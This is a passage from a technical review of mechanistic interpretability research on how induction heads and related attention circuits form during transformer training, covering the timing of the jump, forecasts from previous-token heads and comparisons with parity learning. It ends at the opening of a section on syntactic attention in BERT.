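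A standard transformer with only one layer can't do this, because all its heads read the vectors before any head has added to them. In another method that two-layer models can use, an earlier head copies the position of the previous "Mrs", and the induction head then attends one place past it. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this method in GPT-2.

Ordinary text is a poor test for induction heads because a model might predict a repeated word from memory or grammar. Olsson and colleagues therefore used a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. At each token in the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that came after the same token in the first copy. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes there. A head that puts all its attention there scores 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens scores 0.01. To count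 as an induction head, a head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

Some induction heads do more than copy random tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the researchers found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 that also worked across languages. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. They found many induction heads that can translate, but they give detailed examples for only a few tasks, so it is unclear how much of a large model's behaviour such heads explain.

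### The jump in 34 models

Models usually predict later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones, because they have more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning, and they measure it by comparing the average loss at two positions:

in-context learning score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

(Their formal definition has the opposite sign, but their main chart uses this one.) A score of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier. Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which this score doesn't measure directly.

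The study covered one training run each of 34 transformers. The small models had one to six layers, and some had only attention layers. Six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. In the small models, this rise came somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly over the same period. One-layer models never developed induction heads, and their in-context learning score never rose much.

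The scoring method can't explain this jump, because the in-context learning score comes from the loss, which reflects small improvements, and the prefix-matching score comes directly from the attention weights. Sparse checkpoints and a logarithmic axis can't explain it in the small models either, since the researchers saved a snapshot about every 50 million tokens and plotted the results on a linear axis.

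The jump is also visible in the overall loss, which briefly falls more steeply than before or after. This is unusual, because an improvement in a rare skill would disappear in the average. Repetition is common enough in text that handling it better noticeably lowers the loss. The loss was already falling before the jump as the models learned other things about text, whereas in sparse parity there is nothing else to learn, so the loss stays flat until the jump.

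Some predictions got worse during the window. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The model got much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter". Copying from earlier text would cause that mistake, but a general improvement in language modelling would not.

Oddly, the score ends up at about 0.4 nats in both a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts text better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. A constant score therefore does not show that the mechanism behind it stays the same for the rest of training. Reducing an already low loss by 0.4 nats is probably harder and may take more than induction heads.

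### Do the heads cause the jump?

The heads and the ability might appear together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may first learn to use one layer's output in another at this point, which could make several two-layer mechanisms possible at once.

To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that a head no longer needed help from an earlier layer to see what came before each token. In these "smeared key" models, the key at position j is a mixture of two ordinary keys:

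new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If s is small, the key at "Quimby" is mostly the key for the preceding token, "Mrs", so an induction head can find the right place without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change went through the jump, which ordinary one-layer models never do. Two-layer models with the change went through it earlier than unmodified ones.

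As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head from a trained model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation produced the ability. The smeared keys come closer to showing this, because they changed when both the heads and the ability appeared. They also show that learning the previous-token step accounts for part of the delay in an ordinary two-layer model. Gopalani and Hu found something similar when they gave their network a trained attention layer and most of its plateau disappeared.

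Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one attention head. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of its sudden jump to the end of training. The result is less clear for small models that also have feed-forward layers, where in-context learning can come from interactions between attention and feed-forward layers. Removing one head can also understate its importance if another head does the same job.

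The researchers had no ablations for the full-scale models and only 15 snapshots of each (14 for the largest), taken at step counts that doubled each time. In the models that kept the same batch size, consecutive snapshots fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one was inside the 2.5 to 5 billion token window. One snapshot is too few to tell whether the heads and the score rose at the same time. The researchers therefore describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. The evidence that the heads cause the rise is strong for small models, and the similar curves in large models make a causal link plausible there too.

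### What sets the timing

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule to predict when in training induction heads form. They trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text, with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. For each run, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight lines to the curve, one each for the flat stretch, the rise and the levelling off. They defined the onset as the point where the first two lines meet.

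With six Pythia models added, they had 35 models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The number of tokens N before the onset came out as

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference.

For Pythia, the batch size B is 1,024 sequences and the context length C is 2,048 tokens. The three factors are about 574,000, 78.8 and 18.1, which multiply to about 820 million tokens. At 2.1 million tokens per step, the rise should start around step 391, in the first 0.3% of the run.

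Doubling the batch size cuts the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the steps by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. The onset therefore doesn't depend on the number of tokens or steps alone. Networks trained on sparse parity also need fewer steps when the batches are larger.

The figure of 0.82 billion tokens looks early beside other dates for the same models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that induction heads appeared in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens. Xu divides a head's attention to the right token by what it would be if the head attended evenly everywhere, and counts heads above 50 times. Several such dates are compared here:

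| What the date marks in Pythia | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Start of the rise in prefix-matching score, from the formula of Aoyama and colleagues | 0.82 |
| Start of the rise in accuracy on repeated random text, from their corresponding fit | 0.95 |
| Ability to continue a repeated random sequence, in Howe's five models | between 1.07 and 2.10 |
| Induction heads in the models Tigges and colleagues studied | soon after 2 |
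| First checkpoint in Xu's main series with at least three heads above 50 times | 6.3 |

Most of the differences come from what each date marks. The formula gives the start of the rise. Suppose a score stays at zero until 0.8 billion tokens and then climbs steadily to 0.9 at 2 billion. It passes 0.5 at about 1.47 billion, so a researcher who uses that threshold will report a date about 80% later than the formula gives for the same curve. Accuracy improves even later, because the right token must first overtake every other candidate.

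The date of 6.3 billion tokens depends on which checkpoints Xu used. The main series for Pythia has no checkpoints between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. The model's top induction head was at 3.9 times the level expected from evenly spread attention at 1.07 billion tokens, and at 172 times that level at 6.3 billion. In a separate check at 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found a head already at 125 times that level.

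Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, but this makes the formula seem more accurate than it is. The models were trained on between about 500 and 2 million tokens per step, a range so wide that even rough predictions of the step count would correlate strongly with the observed values once converted to tokens. On the harder test of predicting the number of steps for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still impressive with only two inputs.

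The claim about model size rests mostly on the GPT-2-style models, which have closely spaced checkpoints but go up to only 350 million parameters. The Pythia models all use the same batch size and context length, and the gap in their checkpoints after step 512 could hide sizable differences in timing.

The formula also does badly on the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which were trained on about a million tokens per step with contexts of 8,192 tokens, or about 128 sequences per batch. It gives an onset of about 0.37 billion tokens, but the observed change came at 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap may arise because the formula dates the start of the rise, while the observed range covers the rise itself. The learning rate was still increasing until 1.5 billion tokens, which could have delayed the change. The contexts were also four times longer than Pythia's. Aoyama and colleagues warn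 that very long contexts could delay the heads by giving them more places to search, and that their formula may not hold for such contexts.

Random seeds had little effect on the onset in their experiments. It typically varied by between 2% and 16% across three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length. This differs from parity and is hard to reconcile with the wide variation between Pythia seeds that Baherwani and colleagues found on a text-repetition task. The seed may matter more after the onset, when a model has to turn a partly formed circuit into correct answers.

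The jump does not seem to depend on a particular batch of text either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to an induction head. The most influential examples were spread evenly over the whole run, although the head's score rose sharply in a short part of it. In the window where the head formed, helpful examples from any other stage of training worked better than random ones, and the head went on developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples. The researchers conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs until the change occurs. This resembles the way a weak signal builds up in parity, although the study does not show where in the weights the accumulation happens.

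### How steep the rise is, and when no head forms

The onset and steepness of the rise have partly different causes. Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size changed when the rise began but had no clear effect on its steepness. With longer contexts, the rise began after fewer training steps and was steeper.

A longer context gives the model more tokens per step and more repeated phrases per sequence. To separate these effects, the researchers held the batch size and context length fixed and varied the share of sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the rise steeper. The rise also tended to start earlier, but this difference was not significant in the small number of runs.

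The suddenness of this jump depends partly on the training text. The score rises sharply when the text has plenty of repetition, and climbs slowly from about the same starting point when it has less. No induction head formed when only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either, where more than 95% of the sequences had no repeated pair.

The researchers then looked for the boundary between success and failure, using two numbers to describe repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is followed by B again and the second E by F again, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second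 F ends the sequence, so the reliability is 0.5.

They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, using contexts of 64 tokens. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed if the reliability was 0.3 or more, but not at 0.1 or 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, no head formed even when the frequency was 0.9. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 gives exactly as many repeated pairs as the reverse, yet heads formed only in the reverse case. A few dependable repetitions apparently teach a model to copy better than many misleading ones. The fitted boundary is

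reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

which requires a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5.

This boundary does not hold for real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, a 64-token context has an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of only 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on this text with 64-token contexts did form induction heads. The likely reason is that the artificial text gave every token the same chance of repeating reliably, while in real text some words, such as names, repeat far more reliably than others. A model can learn to copy from those words even when the average reliability is low.

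Repetition was not always enough to produce induction heads, even in artificial text. In another experiment, the researchers generated text in which the next token did not depend on the current one, then added a large amount of repetition. No head in the models trained on this text reached a high prefix-matching score. Some of these models could still complete repeated pairs, so they may have copied in a way the score does not detect.

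### Other attention circuits

Induction heads are one of several kinds of head that researchers have followed through training. Tigges and colleagues tracked four kinds in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many of the public checkpoints, using tasks that depend on them. One task tests whether the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Name-mover heads perform the last step by attending to the right name and copying it. Another task requires a year later than a given one and relies partly on successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday.

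Successor heads appeared at about the same time as induction heads, soon after 2 billion tokens. They faded later in training, but the models stayed good at the task. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the names task. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of repeated words, appeared over a similar period but at different speeds and with different strengths.

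The evidence that this is a series of jumps is thinner than it is for induction heads. Pythia has only three checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens, too few to tell a rapid change from a steady climb. Tigges and colleagues also added up the scores of all the relevant heads at each checkpoint, which, like averaging, can hide jumps in single heads. They do show clearly that the order and approximate timing are similar across model sizes. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned the tasks no faster, perhaps because the heads they needed formed no sooner.

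Attention sinks, which are heads that send much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, do not all appear at once. They make up most of the heads in many trained models. Xu counted them in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. In Pythia 1B, their share of all heads grew from 11% at 6 billion training tokens to 46% at 80 billion and 58% at 300 billion. In OLMoE, it rose from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion and 76% by the end of training. In OLMo 1B, it was 7% at 117 billion tokens and 70% at the next checkpoint examined, at 264 billion.

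Xu describes the first two as gradual ramps and the third as a sharp phase transition, but the contrast largely disappears on a linear scale. In the intervals just described, the share rose by an average of 0.48 percentage points per billion tokens in Pythia, 0.46 in OLMoE and 0.43 in OLMo. The OLMo change looks abrupt mainly because it came late, when checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale are far apart. It may still have been abrupt, since it could have happened in any part of a 147-billion-token gap, but the checkpoints are too far apart to tell.

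Individual heads can also stop performing induction while the model keeps the ability. When Xu searched for induction heads at each checkpoint separately, the first ones to appear in Pythia 1B and OLMoE overlapped with the final ones by only about a third. The two strongest in OLMoE at 20 billion tokens both scored above 150 times the level expected if attention were spread evenly, but fell to 3 times or less by the end of training. Removing Pythia's fading heads early in training lowered its accuracy on a copying test by 10 percentage points, while removing them at the end made no difference because other heads had taken over. A jump in the ability therefore need not match the history of any one head, and tracing only the final heads back through training would miss some that mattered earlier.

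A head's attention pattern can form before or after the head starts to affect the model's predictions. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compares what heads attend to with what happens when researchers remove them. In Pythia 1B at about 1 billion tokens, the previous-token heads already had a strong attention pattern, but removing them did not hurt the model's predictions. In OLMo 1B at 2 billion tokens, heads that would later become attention sinks did not yet attend to the first token, but removing them clearly lowered accuracy. Dates based on attention alone, including several of those above, may miss when a head starts to affect the model's answers.

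More abstract kinds of copying come later. Some researchers attribute learning from a few examples in the prompt to function vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that these emerge after induction heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts that pair sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for food and "bar" for film reviews. To label a new sentence, a model has to find an earlier sentence of the same class and copy its label. The heads that do this work like induction heads, except that they match on meaning rather than on the exact token.

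The tests covered six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and five of the 7-billion-parameter model. At the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens for the smaller model and 42 billion for the larger, both could copy a label that had already appeared twice. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the smaller model also began to hold back when no label had repeated, which the larger one already did at 42 billion. Matching by class came last. The larger model preferred the correct label by 630 billion tokens, with 67% accuracy on 30 prompts, but the smaller one never did, even after 4 trillion tokens.

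So model size matters a great deal for these later skills, although it seems to make little difference to when simple induction heads start to form. But the checkpoints are hundreds of billions of tokens apart, and 30 prompts give only a rough estimate, so we can be much more confident about the order in which the skills appeared than about how suddenly each one did.

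## What can be measured before induction heads appear

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head can form without the induction head, so early signs of the jump may appear there. Researchers have found such signs in public checkpoints and in small models they trained for the purpose. It is less clear whether these signs are hidden progress of the kind seen in parity, because a previous-token head may be useful for other reasons.

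### The previous-token head comes first

Howe took three measurements on the five Pythia models tested on repeated random sequences, which had 70 to 410 million parameters. The copying advantage is the drop in loss from the first copy of a sequence to the second. The prefix-matching score is the best induction head's score. The previous-token score is the highest average share of attention that any early-layer head gives to the preceding token.

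At 1.07 billion training tokens, the models could barely copy. The copying advantage was 0.022 nats, which means they gave the right token about 2% more probability in the second copy, and the prefix-matching score was 0.019. But the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its baseline. At the next checkpoint, after 2.10 billion tokens, the prefix-matching score was 0.93 and the copying advantage was 9.7 nats, which means the right token was about 16,000 times as probable in the second copy.

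*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) independently measured two of the same model sizes and also found a previous-token score of 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens. The score was about 0.01 up to 0.5 billion tokens and 0.95 at 2.10 billion. It rose by about 0.67 per billion tokens between 0.5 and 1.07 billion, and by 0.57 per billion between 1.07 and 2.10 billion, so these checkpoints fit a steady climb from 0.5 billion tokens as well as a jump.

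The order was the same in two other model families, OLMo and OLMo-2. Before testing them, Howe set thresholds of 0.10 for the previous-token score and 2 nats for the copying advantage. At 8 billion tokens, OLMo had a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copying advantage of 0.71 nats, and it passed 2 nats by 12 billion. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 and a copying advantage of −0.14 nats. It could not copy at all at that point, but it could by the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion.

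Counting heads can make previous-token heads seem to form after induction heads. Xu found three strong induction heads in a version of OLMo 1B at 23 billion tokens, but 30 clear previous-token heads only at 117 billion. Induction doesn't need 30 previous-token heads, so when the first one appears is more relevant.

The rise comes much later in OLMo than the batch-and-context formula predicts. *OLMo* (2024) reports training on sequences of 2,048 tokens, with about 21 billion tokens in the first 5,000 steps. That makes about 2,048 sequences per step, twice as many as in Pythia, so the formula predicts that the rise starts at about 1.3 billion tokens. But at 8 billion tokens, the model still gave the right token only about twice as much probability in the second copy as in the first. Because of the formula's prediction, Aoyama and colleagues had thought that even the earliest OLMo checkpoint,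 at 4 billion tokens, probably came too late to show the change.

The formula dates the start of the rise and Howe's threshold marks a later point, which explains part of the difference. In Pythia, however, the threshold came at most 2.6 times as late as the formula's date, compared with roughly six to nine times in OLMo. The learning rate is a more likely explanation for OLMo's larger gap. OLMo's developers raised the rate gradually over those first 5,000 steps, so if the increase was linear, the rate was at 6% of its peak after 1.3 billion tokens. The formula has no term for the learning rate and may fail for runs with a long warm-up. OLMo-2 doesn't settle whether it does, because its jump could have come anywhere between 1 and 21 billion tokens.

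### Forecasting the jump in single runs

Public checkpoints show that the previous-token head forms before induction heads, but they don't show whether models that form it earlier also jump earlier. All five Pythia models changed between the same two checkpoints, and the Pythia runs with extra seeds have no checkpoints between those two either.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, and tested them often during training. The training text was an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it. Some passages were repeated at varying distances, so the models could not just copy from a fixed number of tokens back. Howe defined the jump as the first time the copying advantage was at least 2 nats for two tests in a row.

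The jump came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token score passed 0.10 a median of 975 steps before the jump, and the runs passed that mark in almost the same order as they jumped, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A training-loss threshold, chosen with hindsight to work as well as possible, gave the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, when the jump was already under way.

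The models also improved slightly at copying before the jump, but the timing of this early improvement had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the timing of the jump. The state of one attention head, however, predicted the timing of the jump very well.

The forecast is less impressive in absolute terms, because the runs were so similar that anyone who had seen a few could have predicted the next jump to within a window of about 1,750 steps. Howe used the previous-token head to narrow the window to 300 steps, and it contained the jump in all 15 held-out runs. The correlation also doesn't show that the head determined the timing, because both the head and the jump will appear late in a run that learns everything slowly.

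The lead of 975 steps held in two more tests, one with a wider model and one with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate increased it 2.27-fold, and halving the batch size increased it 2.35-fold. The lead was more stable as a share of the time to the jump. Across 80 runs, the warning came a median of 84% of the way to the jump, and always between 74% and 90%. Using the median, a warning at step 6,000 would predict a jump at about step 7,100. This rule also worked in five new runs with a learning rate Howe had not used before.

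The previous-token score gives no warning of induction heads for the first 84% of the training before they appear, and nobody has explained why. This differs from a parity network, where the relevant weights drift in the right direction from the beginning.

### When the precursor is a false alarm

A warning sign should not appear in a model that will not learn the skill. To check this, Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn induction. Ten trained on the same artificial language without any repeated passages, and five had only one layer.

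None of the ten models without repetition set off the alarm, and their previous-token scores never went above 0.061. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form anyway, but in this language, apart from repetition, the current token contains everything a model needs to predict the next one. Attending to the previous token is therefore useful only as part of copying. This is similar to parity, where one hidden bit is useless without the others.

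Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. In this language, a previous-token head improves predictions whether or not the model can copy. Ten models that could not learn induction all formed the head, between steps 650 and 4,400, so the alarm was false every time.

The repair was to require both a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying at the same test. Together they gave no false alarms in either language. In ten trap-language runs that could learn induction, they predicted the order of the jumps perfectly and appeared a median of 1,900 steps before the jump. Since the head can form early in this language for other reasons, the predictions presumably depended mostly on the copying improvement. If so, early copying helps predict timing in this language, although it does not in the first.

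Fully trained language models seem to need their previous-token heads for induction. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) measured accuracy on an induction test before and after removing the eight or nine strongest of these heads. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, but was 4.40% when other heads from the same layers were removed instead. With such low starting scores, only the Pythia result is convincing. OLMo 1B started at only 1%, and accuracy in OLMoE fell from 4.8% to 0.3% but also fell to 1.3% when other heads were removed.

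The previous-token head can form in more than one way. Li trained small two-layer models with penalties on the weight patterns that previous-token heads normally use. The models learned other ways to attend to the previous token, and all of them eventually learned induction, but it took them 1.4 to 2.9 times as long. Making the circuit harder to build therefore delays the jump, though the penalties may have slowed the induction heads as well as their precursors.

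The absence of a necessary precursor is therefore good evidence that a skill is not about to appear, but its presence is much weaker evidence that the skill is coming, unless one knows what else the precursor is for. This is a serious limitation in ordinary text, where the previous word is often useful in itself for predicting the next one. For example, the best guess for the word after "of" depends heavily on whether "because" or "United States" came before "of". Real text is probably closer to the trap language than to the simpler one.

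### Three parts that have to work together

Even with a finished previous-token head, a model can't copy until the rest of the circuit works. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the parts separately. They showed a two-layer transformer two pictures of handwritten characters, each with a label, then repeated one of the pictures and had the model give its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorise them and had to find the right one earlier in the sequence.

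With five possible labels, random guessing is right 20% of the time. The model first reached about 50% accuracy by dividing its probability between the two labels it had just seen. It stayed there for a long time, then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

To find out what caused the jump, the researchers used a technique they call clamping. They fixed some of the model's internal activity at the correct values from the start of training and let the rest learn normally. This separated three parts of the circuit:

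- attending to the previous token and carrying its information forward
- matching the current token with that information
- copying the label to the output

When the model had to learn only the copying part, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning, and roughly the same happened with only the matching part. When it had to learn both, there was a short plateau and then a jump. Giving the model only the correct previous-token attention made little difference, but giving it the whole first part shortened the jump from about 200,000 steps to 75,000.

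A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose the skill depends on their product, which should be 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², training changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

and b and c in the same way. While the product is small, each part grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. This is the equation that governed the relevant weights in the three-bit parity network.

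Suppose every unfinished part starts at 0.01 and every finished part is fixed at 1. In the units of this equation, the waiting times are:

| Parts still to learn | Time until the product reaches 1% | Time until it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.7 |
| Two | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Three | 95 | 99 |

With three parts to learn, about 96% of the wait passes before their product reaches 1%, although all three parts grow throughout. If one part is already in place, the wait is about twenty times shorter and the change is much less sudden. A previous-token head that forms because it helps with ordinary prediction could therefore make the induction jump happen much earlier.

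The experiments fit this explanation but don't quite prove it. They show that two of the three parts can be learned smoothly when the others already work, but not that all three grow unnoticed during a normal run.

Singh and colleagues also found that training on more kinds of character made matching harder to learn, while training on more labels made copying harder. Either change delayed the jump. A model with only one active head in its second layer still learned the task, but later than one with more active heads, and the delay depended on which head was active.

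Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how long each part of the circuit should take to learn. Their task also requires looking up a label, but among N item-label pairs. They used a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero, and proved that training on unlimited data can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, regardless of the model's size. In experiments, only three of these directions mattered, one for each part of the circuit. A model whose weights could move only in those three directions learned slightly faster than one whose weights could move in all 19.

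They then proved that the parts form in a fixed order, with copying first, matching second and previous-token attention last. Before training, the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. The right label makes up only about 1/N of this average, where N is the number of pairs, but that is enough to produce a small gradient toward copying. Matching depends on a first-layer signal that is also diluted by about 1/N, so its gradient is nearer 1/N². Once those two parts work, the gradient toward previous-token attention is strong, so it forms quickly. The total wait grows like N², so doubling the number of pairs makes it about four times as long.

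Real models behave differently in both respects. In Pythia and OLMo, the previous-token head appears before induction, not at the end. One reason may be that the head has other uses in real text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in Howe's simpler language it had no other use and still gave an early warning. The difference may also depend on how each study dates a part. Howe's warning came at an attention score of only 0.10, while Muşat and colleagues dated each part to when it reached half strength.

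Aoyama and colleagues found that doubling the context length reduced the number of training steps before induction heads began to form. In the theoretical task, extra pairs only make the right one harder to find, and each sequence tests a single prediction. A longer stretch of real text also gives the model more predictions to learn from at each step. The N² result probably describes a real disadvantage of long contexts, but other benefits can outweigh it.

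### Looking for earlier signs

The previous-token head is a fairly late sign of induction heads, so researchers have looked for earlier changes. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried a method that doesn't require knowing the mechanism in advance. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters on text from the Pile and estimated how freely its weights could vary at each point in training without raising the loss.

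The local learning coefficient, λ, is defined by the volume of a region around a minimum of the loss. The region contains all nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and its volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. For a single weight w with loss w², the region's width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. The loss w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and λ is 1/4. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights barely increase the loss.

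The researchers divided training at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off. They then checked what the model had learned in each stage:

| Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions based on the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Use of word position; common phrases of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token attention rises in two first-layer heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer; later tokens become easier to predict |

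They found no clear change in a fifth and final stage.

The second stage contains the best candidate for hidden progress. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose, meaning that the second-layer heads began to read from the same part of the token vectors that the first-layer heads wrote to. Hoogland and colleagues report that this happened before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Some first-layer heads did begin to attend slightly more to the previous token in the same stage, while the model was learning common phrases. This supports the idea that previous-token attention helps predict ordinary text before induction exists, though the researchers say only that such heads may have helped with the phrases.

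The method has weaknesses as a warning system. A levelling-off in the coefficient marks the end of a stage but doesn't identify the next skill. The researchers also knew which heads to check for composition because they had seen the finished model. The coefficient fell during the third stage, for reasons they could not explain, so it does not always rise as new structure forms.

Li looked for early signs in Pythia and found none. The connection between the future previous-token head and the future induction heads was no stronger than its baseline at 0.5 billion tokens, and it strengthened in the same window as copying. At 1.07 billion tokens, the future previous-token head ranked near the bottom of all heads on a measure of how a head's weights handle position, so nobody could have used that measure to pick it out in advance. One checkpoint later, it was in the top tenth. Pythia's checkpoints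 are too far apart to rule out a short period of composition like the one in the smaller model.

Xu did find an early change in the output of Pythia 1B's strongest final induction head. The head's participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions its output uses across many test sequences, rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head still showed no preference for the right token. Xu calls this a twelvefold lead because the head passed the induction threshold at 6.3 billion tokens in the main series. But the separate check at 2.1 billion had already found an induction head, so the true lead may be less than fourfold. The ratio also rises in heads that go on to do other things, so it can't be used to tell which function a head is specialising in.

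### How induction heads compare with parity

Judged by its outputs, the induction jump looks a lot like parity. A copying advantage of 0.022 nats is close to zero, and the metric is continuous, so strict scoring can't account for much of the apparent suddenness. Aoyama and colleagues also tracked the right token's rank, which would show gradual improvement long before that token came first. The rank improved abruptly too, only slightly before accuracy did. The match is imperfect because Howe's models improved a little before the jump, and the model with handwritten characters stayed at 50% instead of at chance. In both cases, though, most of the skill arrived suddenly.

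There is less evidence of steady growth inside the network. Previous-token attention usually appears late in the plateau, and its rise also needs explaining. The early composition in Hoogland and colleagues' model is more like the drift of the relevant weights in sparse parity, but that model has only 3 million parameters. No one has yet found a measure that moves steadily towards induction throughout the plateau in a large language model.

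The two cases differ most in whether partial solutions help. Finding only some of the hidden bits does not improve a parity network's predictions. A language model can predict better by attending to the previous token, or by favouring words that have already appeared, before it can do induction. How much these partial solutions help depends on the text, since in Howe's simpler language the precursor formed only when the whole circuit could form.

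The time at which induction heads appear depends on the batch size, context length and learning rate, and much less on the seed. Howe's slowest run took only 31% longer than the fastest, whereas parity runs with different starting weights finish at very different times. Rewards for learning individual parts of an induction head could explain this difference by making the timing depend less on the starting weights, but no experiment has tested this directly.

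Induction heads seem to be partly a case of parity-like learning. Several parts have to work together before copying improves much, which can produce a plateau and a jump by the same mathematics as in parity. But ordinary text probably helps the model build at least one of those parts beforehand. Researchers could measure how much it helps, using fairly little compute, by training one-layer models, which can't learn induction, on ordinary text and saving checkpoints often. If previous-token heads formed there as early as they do in deeper models, induction could not be what produces them, and the model would only have to learn the remaining parts of the circuit together, as in parity.

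## Syntactic attention and grammar in masked language models

A previous-token head usually forms before induction heads appear and gives some warning of them. Similarly, when a masked language model learns grammar, some of its attention heads begin to focus on grammatically related words, and soon afterwards the model gets much better at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Chen and colleagues recorded this sequence in BERT and then interfered with it during training, so their evidence about causation is unusually direct.

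### Reading a parse from attention

In a dependency parse, every word in a sentence except one has a parent, which is the word it modifies or depends on. In "The children watched a noisy parade", the exception is the verb, "watched". "Children" is its subject and "parade" its object, so both have "watched" as their parent. "The" depends on "children", while "a" and "noisy" depend on "parade". If a model has to guess "parade", the best clues are two of that word's grammatical neighbours, "watched" and "noisy".

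In a trained BERT, one head may link adjectives with their nouns and another may link verbs with their objects. Chen and colleagues call this tendency syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they use each head's attention weights to guess the parse, taking a word's parent to be the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. If a head's weight from "noisy" to "parade" is 0.6, and no other weight to or from "noisy" is as large, the guessed parent is "parade", which is correct.

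No single head is good at every grammatical relation, so the researchers pick the most accurate head for each one. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parents these heads predict correctly. In the example, five words have parents, so four correct predictions would give a score of 80%. The researchers computed the score on 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents with known parses.

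An attention head can find the parents of some words without any grammar. In the example, a head that always attends to the next word finds the parents of "The" and "noisy". A sudden rise in the score is therefore more informative than its level.

BLiMP tests a model's grammar through its outputs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each set covers one grammatical contrast. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT can't directly give the probability of a whole sentence, so a sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities that BERT gives to each correct token when only that token is masked. The model is correct if the acceptable sentence scores higher, and random guessing is right 50% of the time.

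### Two breaks in quick succession
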